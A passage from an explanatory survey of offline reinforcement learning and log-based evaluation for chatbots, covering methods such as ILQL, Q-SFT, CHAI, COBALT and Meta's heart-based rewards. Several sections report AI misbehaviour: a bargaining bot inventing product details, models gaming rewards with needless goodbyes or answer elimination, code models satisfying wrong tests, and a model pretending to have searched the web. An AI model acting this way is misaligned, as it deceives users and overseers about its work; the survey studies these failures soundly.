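The maximum in the target covers every possible reply, including replies that never appear in the log, for which the network's estimates are guesses. Suppose 1,000 untried replies would each solve 30% of cases, and the network's estimates are randomly off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will usually be about 62%, and Q-learning uses that one as its target. The error then spreads back through the conversation, one reply at a time.

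In online learning this optimism is useful because it leads the system to try the overrated reply and lower the estimate when the reply fails. In offline learning the system can't try the reply during training, so the estimate stays high and the finished policy chooses it. The main offline methods for dialogue differ mostly in how they prevent this.

### Staying close to ordinary language

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, trained chatbots on what people had typed to earlier chatbots. Each action is a single token from a vocabulary of 20,000, so at every step the maximum is taken over 20,000 estimates and may pick a bad one. The reward counted signs of enjoyment in the user's messages, such as laughter and positive sentiment, and also gave the bot credit for asking questions. The bot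 trained with plain Q-learning earned the easy part of this reward by asking a question every turn, always at the maximum length of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

The researchers' main remedy was a KL penalty toward the pretrained language model, applied at every token. They also made the target values pessimistic by computing each one several times, using dropout to switch off a different random part of the network each time, and keeping the lowest result. Where the log has little data, the results vary more, so the lowest one falls further below the average.

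Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) ran a larger follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, using about 45,000 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. They devised 30 possible rewards and kept those that were higher for replies users had upvoted. Then 80 paid raters chatted with the new bots and scored them on five seven-point scales, for a total between 5 and 35. The last column shows how well each bot drew out the intended reactions, relative to the average.

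| Bot | Total rating | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with pessimistic targets | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Q-learning restricted to tokens sampled from the language model | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with the KL penalty | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| The same, with a softer maximum | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The KL penalty helped much more than the pessimistic targets and clearly beat the other offline methods. But people still preferred the bot trained without reinforcement learning. The bots trained with it did elicit more of the intended reactions, so part of the problem was the choice of reactions. They also repeated themselves, and Jaques and colleagues suspect the bots had so little data that they settled on a few kinds of conversation that had gone well in the log. Among bots trained on a single reward,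 the one rewarded for not repeating itself got the highest total, 15.48, but this was no better than the bot without reinforcement learning.

### Bargaining over prices

A clearer goal makes it easier to tell whether a method works. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained a chatbot to sell items on the classified-ads site Craigslist. Its training log contained 6,682 advertisements, with conversations in which paid workers played buyer and seller. The reward was ten times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation failed.

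CHAI values whole replies instead of tokens. The language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on the log, writes five possible replies. The program also draws five possible prices, scores all 25 combinations with the learned values and tends to pick the higher-scoring ones. Training uses the same restriction, so the maximum in the target covers only replies that the language model proposes:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a_1, \dots, a_N \sim \pi_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid s')}\left[\max_{i}\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s', a_i)\right]$$

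Here $\pi_{\text{LM}}$ is the fine-tuned language model with its price sampler. An odd string of tokens with an inflated value can't enter the target, because the language model is very unlikely to generate it.

Against five automated buyers, the best version of CHAI closed 89% of its sales and earned an average of 67% of the list price, counting failed sales as zero. The language model alone closed 33% and earned 21%. Both used the same GPT-2, so the values account for nearly all of that difference. An earlier system closed fewer sales than CHAI (80%) but earned nearly as much (66%). It chose from hand-designed moves such as greetings and counteroffers, while CHAI needed far less hand design.

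Sixteen people also bargained with three of the bots and rated them on fluency, coherence, relevance and how human they seemed, but not on bargaining skill. CHAI scored 15.8 out of 20, compared with 12.8 for the language model and 11.3 for a version of the earlier system. That version was weak, having closed only 42% of its sales to the automated buyers.

CHAI's reward did not depend on whether its messages were true. In one conversation about a used iPhone, its messages to the buyer described the phone as a month old and said it came with a charger, but the advertisement mentioned neither. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would have to include truthfulness to discourage such unsupported claims.

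### Learning from the best logged replies

Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) avoids untried replies by never taking a maximum over them. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, instead estimate how good the better logged replies are. They fit $V$ to the values of logged actions with a lopsided squared error, called an expectile loss:

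$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\lvert \tau - \mathbf{1}(u < 0) \rvert\, u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the ordinary average. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the loss penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates, so $V$ rises toward the value of the best logged action.

Suppose that support staff in the printer example sometimes asked about the light. In 20% of those conversations they used the answer and gave the matching fix, which worked 90% of the time. In the rest they ignored it and gave a general fix that worked 35% of the time. Staff therefore solved 46% of cases after asking, which is worse than guessing. A method that values the question by what staff usually did next would learn not to ask it. ILQL instead values the question by an expectile of these success rates, which is 73% with $\tau$ at 0.9 and 88% with $\tau$ at 0.99, so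 it would learn to ask and then use the answer.

The targets for $Q$ are $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error, so a lucky outcome counts only as part of an average. When the system writes a reply, it adjusts the token probabilities of a model $\hat\mu$ that imitates the log:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\mu(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

This is the same tilt that solves the KL-penalized objective, with the advantage $Q - V$ in place of the reward. A developer can change $\beta$ without retraining. Another term in the loss lowers the values of tokens that are rare in the log.

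The main test was the picture-guessing game that Levine described, with another model playing the partner. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Find the picture | Also avoid yes-or-no answers | Also avoid other uninformative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all conversations | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitating the best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Values of what people did next | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
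| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

On the original goal, ILQL had no advantage because people in the logged conversations were already pursuing it well. The large gains came when the reward changed and most logged questions became bad examples. Even then, simpler values, calculated as if people would carry on as usual, achieved about 90% of the improvement over imitation. Planning around better future replies added the rest. A version of Jaques and colleagues' method that Snell and colleagues tested on the second goal scored −10.05, barely better than imitation.

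ILQL used the smallest GPT-2 model. Training took twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning and required three networks, while generating text required two.

### Values as probabilities

A language model outputs probabilities rather than values, so ILQL adds an output layer with random initial weights to estimate the values. Hong and colleagues argue that this discards much of what the model learned from text. They also criticize the squared-error loss because its target keeps changing and training becomes unstable in larger networks. Their method, Q-SFT, uses the model's existing token probabilities to represent the values.

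The method assumes that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each logged token gets a weight $w$ equal to its estimated value, and training maximizes

$$w \log p_\theta(a \mid s) + \sum_{a' \neq a} \frac{1 - w}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \log p_\theta(a' \mid s), \qquad w = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p_{\bar\theta}(a' \mid s')}{\hat\mu(a' \mid s')}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If $w$ is 1, this is maximum likelihood training. If $w$ is lower, the leftover weight is spread thinly over all the other tokens. The probability that results is close to $\mu(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$, which is why the formula for $w$ divides by the logging policy's probability to get the value back. At the support desk where staff gave reply B 10% of the time and it solved 60% of problems, B's probability would be about 0.06, and dividing by 0.1 recovers 0.6.

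Hong and colleagues prove that, except for negligible values, the learned probability never exceeds the true value, though it can be far lower for rare replies. When the system writes, it multiplies the imitation model's probabilities by an exponential of $p_\theta$, without dividing by $\hat\mu$ again. The low estimates guard against rare replies but can therefore also hold back good ones. With a full vocabulary, for example, reply A at the support desk would have a $p_\theta$ of about 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3), so the published formula would favor A over B, although B works twice as often.

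Q-SFT did fairly well in tests. For Twenty Questions, it learned from 100,000 logged games about 158 objects, with GPT-3.5 playing both sides. It scored −13.1, meaning about 13 questions or wrong guesses, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. Q-SFT used a model with 345 million parameters, while GPT-3.5 scored −13.2 with only a good prompt. None of them played well, since questions that halve the possibilities each time would identify the object in about eight. In the simulated store WebShop, Q-SFT scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for imitation and 0.60 for the prompted GPT-3.5.

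### Simulated users

A developer can use old conversations to build a simulated user for the assistant to practice on, instead of estimating values directly. The assistant can try replies that don't appear in those conversations, and the simulated user responds. Maximum likelihood suits building this simulator, because a simulated user should behave as people do, including making mistakes. Levine proposed simulating users as one use for a model of people.

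The log can also be simulated. In 2023, Hong, Levine and Dragan described a method in which a language model writes imagined conversations between two people from a description of a task, such as teaching. Offline reinforcement learning then looks for a better strategy than those in the conversations. This reduces the need for real transcripts, but the assistant learns from reactions a language model generated, which may differ from how people actually react.

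Small errors in a simulated user can add up. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, compare a policy's expected reward with real users and with simulated ones over $H$ turns. If $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulated user's behavior differs from a real user's at turn $i$, and no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$, then

$$\lvert J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \rvert \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H - i)\, \delta_i$$

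An early error counts more because it affects every later turn. If rewards arrive every turn and the error is the same at each turn, the total error is at most 15 times the per-turn error for a 5-turn conversation and 210 times for a 20-turn one. If the only reward comes at the end, the same argument gives a limit proportional to the number of turns.

A similar formula applies to training on fixed logs, where the assistant's own replies can lead to situations the logs don't cover. For example, a math tutor trained only on an expert's conversations has never seen a student confused by one of its own mistakes.

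Wang and colleagues tested three ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model. The first used fixed conversation histories, the second used a language model prompted to act as a user, and the third used a simulated user fine-tuned on example conversations. The tasks were math tutoring, scored by accuracy, and document editing, scored by overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Math | Editing |
|---|---|---|
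| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Prompted simulated user | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulated user | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Training with a prompted simulated user made the editing model worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues found that such users tend to accept bad work or give away the answer, so the assistant learns to rely on that. Fine-tuning the simulated user fixed the problem. Its improvements over the prompted user in math and over fixed histories in editing are less certain, because both were within the variation between runs.

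The fine-tuned user may not be much like a person, either. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a way to match human behavior, but the example conversations came from a larger language model playing the user. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to imitate a better simulated user and that this helps, but not how closely either model resembles real people.

### Reusing old attempts at code and math

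*DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses stored conversations but avoids learning values. A model attempts each math problem several times. After a wrong answer, a program tells it to think again, for up to five turns in total. Each attempt gets a return $R$, which is higher for solving the problem in fewer turns and lower for repeating answers. *DRIFT* then fine-tunes the model on the final answers, weighting each in proportion to $e^{R/\beta}$.

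One method applies the exponential tilt to whole conversations. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a discount of 0.9 per turn, a success on the first turn counts 2.7 times as much as one on the second. Across six benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 46.4% to 60.5%, compared with 60.2% for an online method that took much longer to train. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 55.6%, slightly below the online method's 56.1%.

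The score counts a problem as solved if any of five answers is right. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that never repeats an answer can get full marks by elimination, and Mu and colleagues saw the model trained with the online method guess this way. They designed DRIFT for short tasks with a reliable checker and left human feedback and open-ended dialogue to future work.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, use stored conversations only as starting points:

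1. A reference model tries each programming problem 16 times, writing up to three programs per try. After each program it sees one of the tests that failed.
2. The researchers keep tries with at least one correct program, discard problems that are too easy and select at most four tries per problem.
3. They cut each try into partial conversations.
4. The model in training writes only the next program for each partial conversation, and hidden tests score it.

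COBALT therefore trains on new replies and rewards but takes the conversation histories from old data. This avoids the slowest part of online training, which is generating complete new conversations for every update. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, COBALT raised one 8-billion-parameter model from 22.7% to 31.7% and another from 32.3% to 38.5%. Ordinary training on single programs had already brought the two models to 27.7% and 34.7%. Both models kept improving over eight turns, although COBALT trained on at most three.

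COBALT can ignore later turns because the model can still write a correct program on its next turn, whatever it wrote before. Chen and colleagues call this one-step recoverability. They also prove that ignoring the change in histories reduces performance only slightly if the trained model stays close to the reference model.

In many conversations, a mistake can't be repaired later. A customer who hangs up after a rude reply won't see a better one. COBALT also rewards each step only for its own result, so the question about the printer light would earn a reward of zero, and the model would learn to guess instead of asking. COBALT can teach a model to repair mistakes with little compute, but it doesn't teach the model to plan.

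The feedback comes from code tests rather than people, so researchers can score a new program immediately. A company with a log of customer conversations can't do the same, because no program can determine how a customer would have reacted to a different reply. Even in code, the training made models rely too much on feedback. When the researchers deliberately included wrong tests, one trained model broke its program to satisfy them in 855 cases, up from 229 before training. Adding wrong tests to the stored conversations cut this to 85. People's complaints can be wrong too, so an assistant trained on them would also need examples of wrong feedback.

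### Why the tasks have stayed small

The research has moved from chat and bargaining toward games, math and code, largely because a program can check the results. Verma and colleagues chose price bargaining because few public conversation datasets had a clear goal and a recorded result. Companies have much larger logs, but often don't know whether the user succeeded. Levine notes that some tasks may have only a handful of complete dialogues.

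Even when the result of a conversation is known, it provides little information about individual replies. A conversation with ten replies of 200 tokens each involves 2,000 choices and may have a single outcome. Value learning shares information between conversations, but this can also spread a bad estimate. Hong and colleagues concede that offline reinforcement learning has not reliably done better than supervised fine-tuning across various dialogue tasks. Their largest text model was five times the size of their main one but still tiny by current standards. Q-SFT gained more than ILQL from the larger models, so the right loss may remove part of the obstacle, but nobody has shown this for a modern assistant.

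A new strategy is also hard to test because it leads to conversations that aren't in the log, so someone has to play the user. Automated buyers, question-answering models and simulated students are easy to use, but they are predictable in ways that people are not. Jaques and colleagues tested their bots on 80 people and found that the bots did worse than the untrained model. A simulated user programmed to laugh and express pleasure might have hidden this problem.

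The potential gain also depends on the log. If most people already pursue the goal well, imitation is hard to beat, as ILQL's first column of results shows. If nobody ever took a useful step, there are no good steps to stitch together. The best case is a log like that of the two IT experts, with good steps scattered among mediocre conversations. A large support company probably has such a log and could check which cases stayed solved. It could then use the same transcripts to train one model on values and another by imitation, and compare them on real customers.

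## Can logs predict how a new model will do with users?

A company with several newly trained models can use its logs to estimate how each would do with customers, then test only the promising ones live. Even a mediocre estimate can reduce the number of live tests needed. In the earlier example where one idea in ten worked, a company needed 12.5 live tests to find each real improvement. An offline check that passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones would cut this to about four, because only 26 of every 100 ideas (8 good and 18 bad) would go on to a live test.

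Off-policy evaluation uses data that one policy produced to estimate how another would do. The company can reweight the outcomes in its log so that replies the new model is more likely to write count for more. It can have the new model write new replies and use a reward model to predict how people would react. Or it can simulate the interaction, including what happens after the reply.

### Reweighting a health coach's choices

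Importance weighting uses real outcomes, but its weights become extreme when replies are long. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the weights for agents doing tasks such as online shopping spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The method tended to rank better agents lower, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 between estimated and actual scores.

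The method is better suited to policies that choose among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied it to a chatbot that gives advice based on people's own health data. Seven students used the chatbot over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies. The language model stayed fixed. The policy decided only whether to use a tool, such as web search or a program that plots data, and whether to answer briefly or in detail.

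Always using a tool had the highest estimated score, 0.30 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52), compared with 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20) for never using one. This score combined users' ratings with tool results and engagement, using weights that depended on how much each user knew about health. The choice of weights determined which policy scored higher, because without them never using a tool did slightly better on users' ratings and on the other measures.

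The average also hid a large difference between users. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. The study had only seven users in four groups, so this result may reflect just one or two people. Ozolcer and Bae also had to reconstruct the old policy's probabilities from the log, and they evaluated each reply separately, ignoring its effect on the rest of the conversation. The study is a good reason to check results for each group of users, but it can't show which policy is better, because nobody tried the alternatives on people.

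### Predicting hearts at Meta

A new language model usually changes the wording of every reply, so its developer has to predict reactions to text that isn't in the log. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Meta AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

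The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. When the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down ratings. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who like a chatbot probably give more hearts and return more often. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average share of replies hearted, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a few extra hearts.

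Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on one million replies, a tenth of which had received hearts. At the usual rate, it takes about 100 million replies to collect that many hearts. They labeled all the other replies zero, which is fine for predicting hearts but would be a mistake in a model of satisfaction. The model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

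To test the reward model as a predictor, the researchers took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts. Each version answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers averaged its reward scores. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate in live A/B tests. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful for deciding what to test. As in the translation experiments, many errors on single replies cancel out in the average. The researchers caution that slower signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict.

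### Training for hearts

Meta then used the reward model to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the training program reinforced the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, each on its own set of prompts. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts and randomly assigned users to them, with at least one million prompts for each version.

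| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness, safety and hearts | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

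The aggressive version's 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned whole users to each version. If each user sent ten prompts, a correlation of just 0.03 between the same user's reactions would make the moderate version's gain statistically insignificant. The aggressive version's gain would remain significant even after a much larger correction.

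The trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also tended to close conversations, asking about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it replied with another farewell each time.

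Goodbyes account for little of the gain, though. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Even if adding a goodbye caused that doubling, the extra goodbyes would have raised the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes that were harder to notice, probably the warmer tone.

### Why a good predictor can fail under training

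The reward model ranked all three versions correctly by hearts, but it failed as a guide to quality. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet among the three versions, helpfulness fell as the heart score rose. The extra objective may have caused some of that drop by leaving less of the training for helpfulness.

Let a reply's score $S$ be the sum of its quality $Q$ and everything else that affects the score, $E$. The difference between the average scores of models A and B is then

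$$\bar S_A - \bar S_B = (\bar Q_A - \bar Q_B) + (\bar E_A - \bar E_B)$$

Ordinary models say goodbye about equally often, so a bonus for goodbyes adds about the same amount to each model's score and cancels out when the models are compared. But a model trained to raise $S$ can do so by raising either $Q$ or $E$. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, half of the expected gain from picking the best of four replies comes from $E$. That share will probably grow once the easy improvements in quality have been made.

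The data alone can't prevent this. A contented user who is about to leave tends to get a goodbye and may also give a heart, so goodbyes and hearts go together in the log. But saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello doesn't make that person contented. A second reward model trained on the same log would probably learn the same association. Training can also produce replies that hardly occur in the log, such as a fourth goodbye in a row, whose scores are mostly guesses. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

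### When the new model is too different

A predictor can also fail on models that were not trained to raise its score. Li, Nath and colleagues, also at Meta, trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026). They used it to score candidate models' replies in 4,832 stored conversations, then compared the scores with engagement over seven days in A/B tests.

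The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had finalized their method. The classifier's score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of them, all among the 35 comparisons between models in different capability tiers.

The researchers had already fitted a correction to earlier experiments that combined the score with other facts known before a test, including which model was in the higher tier. With the correction, no prediction had the wrong direction, and the F1 score for detecting real differences rose from 34% to 81%. Of 75 predicted differences, the live tests confirmed 58 and were inconclusive on the other 17. For models in the same tier, F1 rose only from 63% to 67%, which could be chance, so the correction worked mainly by using the results of earlier comparisons between tiers. Li and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which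 models to test, but still rely on A/B tests to decide what to launch.

Ordinary benchmarks may be even less reliable. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares offline tests with live results, including how often users dismissed suggestions. For one test, the 95% interval for the rank correlation with dismissals was −0.95 to −0.09 in one phase and −0.92 to +0.34 in the other. Another relationship changed sign between phases. The paper treats these results as hypotheses rather than "a validated offline ranking of online performance."

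Statistical corrections can help when a company has human ratings of an old model's replies but only an AI judge's scores for the new one. Suppose the judge overrates short replies by 5 points and long ones by 20. If 10% of the old model's replies are long, comparing the judge's scores with the human ratings gives an average error of 6.5 points. But if 90% of the new model's replies are long, the judge's average error is 18.5 points, so subtracting 6.5 leaves the estimate 12 points too high.

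Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, fix this by giving more weight to old replies that resemble the new ones. They use optimal transport, a way of matching one set of points to another at the lowest total cost. A program turns each reply, with its prompt, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each new reply then passes an equal share of weight to the old replies closest to it. The estimate is

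$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

where $\hat g$ is the judge's score, $\tilde z_j$ are the new replies, and $g_i$ is the human rating of old reply $z_i$, which has weight $w_i$. This resembles the doubly robust estimate, but similarity replaces the ratio of probabilities, so the method also works for models whose probabilities are secret.

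The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a public collection of people's choices between pairs of replies. With a panel of small models as the judge, the estimated win rates were off by 4.9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 8.6 and 7.5 without the reweighting. On another dataset, the errors were 7 and 10 points and varied widely between runs.

With errors of that size, the method can rule out a much worse model but can't detect the two-point improvements that companies often look for. The test used older models and single replies, and it measured raters' preferences instead of users' outcomes. The method also assumes that the two models answer questions from the same population, and that the judge makes similar errors on similar replies.

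### Replaying old conversations

The simplest simulation reuses a real conversation up to the user's latest message and has the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and the researchers compared its counts with the rates of the same misbehavior after release.

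Among the kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the worst case, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 incidents of this per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

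The replay predicts what the model will do, not how users will react. Predicting reactions requires a program that simulates whatever responds to the model. Liu and colleagues train such a program, called a "world model", on old runs of an agent. After each action by the new agent, the world model generates what the agent would see next, until the task ends. In six tests, the average rank correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.82. Most of the agents were versions of one agent, set to act at random anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so the task was mainly to rank them by how randomly they acted. The environments were benchmarks such as a simulated shop, which are more predictable than people.

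Simulating people for a few turns may still help. When Li and colleagues continued 1,000 conversations with a simulated user, F1 was 68% with no extra turns, 82% with three, and 76% with eight. In a larger sample, the gain from three turns was about 7 points and could be due to chance.

The limited benefit is unsurprising, because simulated users differ systematically from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people. The simulated users gave more uniformly positive feedback, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. They were especially poor at representing speakers of African American Vernacular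 English.

### Who asked which model?

Many products offer several models, and either the user or an automatic router chooses which one answers. The log then has results for every model, but comparing them can be badly misleading. Suppose a router sends most easy requests to a fast model and most hard ones to a strong model:

| | Fast model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests solved | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
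| Hard requests solved | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All requests solved | 85% | 63.5% |
| Expected with equal numbers of each | 65% | 77.5% |

The strong model is better at both kinds of request, yet its overall success rate is more than 20 points lower. This happens because difficulty affects both which model answers and how well it does, a problem statisticians call confounding. The company can correct for this if the log records difficulty, but the log often omits the factor that matters, especially when that factor is the user's taste.

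Suppose half of all readers like short summaries and approve of 90% of them, while the other half approve of 50%. If only the first half choose a model that writes short summaries, its approval rate in the log will be 90%, although the rate among all readers would be 70%. A reward model trained on this log would also overrate short summaries, because it would learn only from people who like them.

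Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, propose adding a small randomized experiment. Their method has three steps:

1. For a small sample of requests, the company picks the model at random and records how users judge the output. Fans of short summaries are then no more likely than others to get one.
2. It uses this sample to learn the average outcome $r^*(x, m)$ when a user with request $x$ receives output $m$.
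3. It runs each model on many stored requests, scores the outputs with $r^*$ and averages the results.

The value of model $a$ is then

$$\mu(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(\cdot \mid x, a)}\left[r^*(x, m)\right]$$

where $p(\cdot \mid x, a)$ is the distribution of the model's outputs when rerun on $x$. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, the randomized sample and the reruns are enough to determine this value. The large log isn't needed for a fair comparison, but it can make the estimate of $r^*$ more precise.

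The assumptions are fairly strict. The model must affect the outcome only through its output, so a difference in speed or reputation would invalidate the result. The reruns must use the same documents and other inputs as the original requests. The proof covers only single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden traits influence what the model sees next. It also covers only models included in the experiment, so at least a few users still have to try each one.

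The researchers tested several ways of using the log on news summaries from 20 models, with an AI judge supplying the scores. They measured regret, which is how far the model chosen for each article fell short of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The log held 2,000 cases:

| Data used | Regret with 20 randomized cases | Regret with 200 randomized cases |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized sample only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
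| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomized cases, but with 200, the randomized sample alone did slightly better. These differences are small. In a repeat with a log of 20,000 cases, regret with 20 randomized cases fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140 for the method that ignores the log. Since that method doesn't use the log, the drop can only be chance.

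Jin and Syrgkanis simulated both the log and the experiment by drawing from the same stored summaries, so the results don't show how strong confounding is in a real product. In a similar test on code, the best method depended on how much weight the score gave to fixing the bug relative to features such as a small, focused change. They conclude that a company would still need a live randomized trial to choose among the methods.

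## How much of what live interaction teaches is missing from logs?

A log records outcomes only for the replies that were sent. A model can guess how other replies would have done, usually from similar ones, but nobody can check the guess without new data. The risk of a wrong guess grows as the new policy departs from the old one. It also matters whether the company lacks new replies or new human judgments, because replies cost much less to get.

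### Measuring coverage

A log covers a new policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

where $\mu$ is the logging policy. The smallest such $C$ is the largest importance weight that the new policy could produce. At the support desk, where staff gave reply B in 10% of cases, $C$ is 10 for a policy that always gives B. For a policy that sometimes gives a reply D that staff never used, $C$ is infinite.

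Suppose a new policy gives B half the time and D the other half. Self-normalized importance weighting estimates its success rate at 60%, nearly twice the staff's 33%, because it counts only the cases with B. The true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how often D succeeds. The importance weights average 0.5 when they should average about 1, which is a sign that something is wrong. This check is much less useful for long replies, because the replies with the largest weights are usually missing from the log.

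Training on preference pairs also gives no direct signal about untested replies. The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss depends only on the model's relative odds of giving the two replies in each logged pair. If the log compares only A and B, a model that gives A 40% of the time and B 60% has the same loss as one that gives A 4%, B 6% and the untested D 90%.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail badly in this way even when it fits the log almost perfectly. DPO is safe only if the log covers every policy that training might produce. Even then, the possible shortfall grows in proportion to $C$, so a small error on the logged replies can become a large error on other replies. Reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty needs less coverage. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's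 KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, so the log has to cover only policies within that distance.

The KL penalty works because the training program samples the model's own replies and can detect when they drift from the reference model, without anyone having to rate them. Song and colleagues added such a penalty to DPO and tested it on Reddit summaries. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49.

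Training on logged replies can also raise the probability of a better reply that the log lacks. Song and colleagues describe a case where this can happen with three replies that share features. For example, if a detailed answer beats a brief one, a still more detailed answer may be even better, or it may be too long, and the log doesn't contain the evidence to tell which.

### What "online" usually means

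In most experiments that compare offline and online training, the online model writes fresh replies and a reward model or a program scores them, so these experiments don't compare logs with live users.

| Training | Who writes the replies | Who judges them | Live users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a log | An earlier model or staff | People, in the past | No |
| With a reward model | The model in training | A model trained on past judgments | No |
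| With a checker | The model in training | A program that tests the answer | No |
| With live feedback | The latest released model | People, now | Yes |

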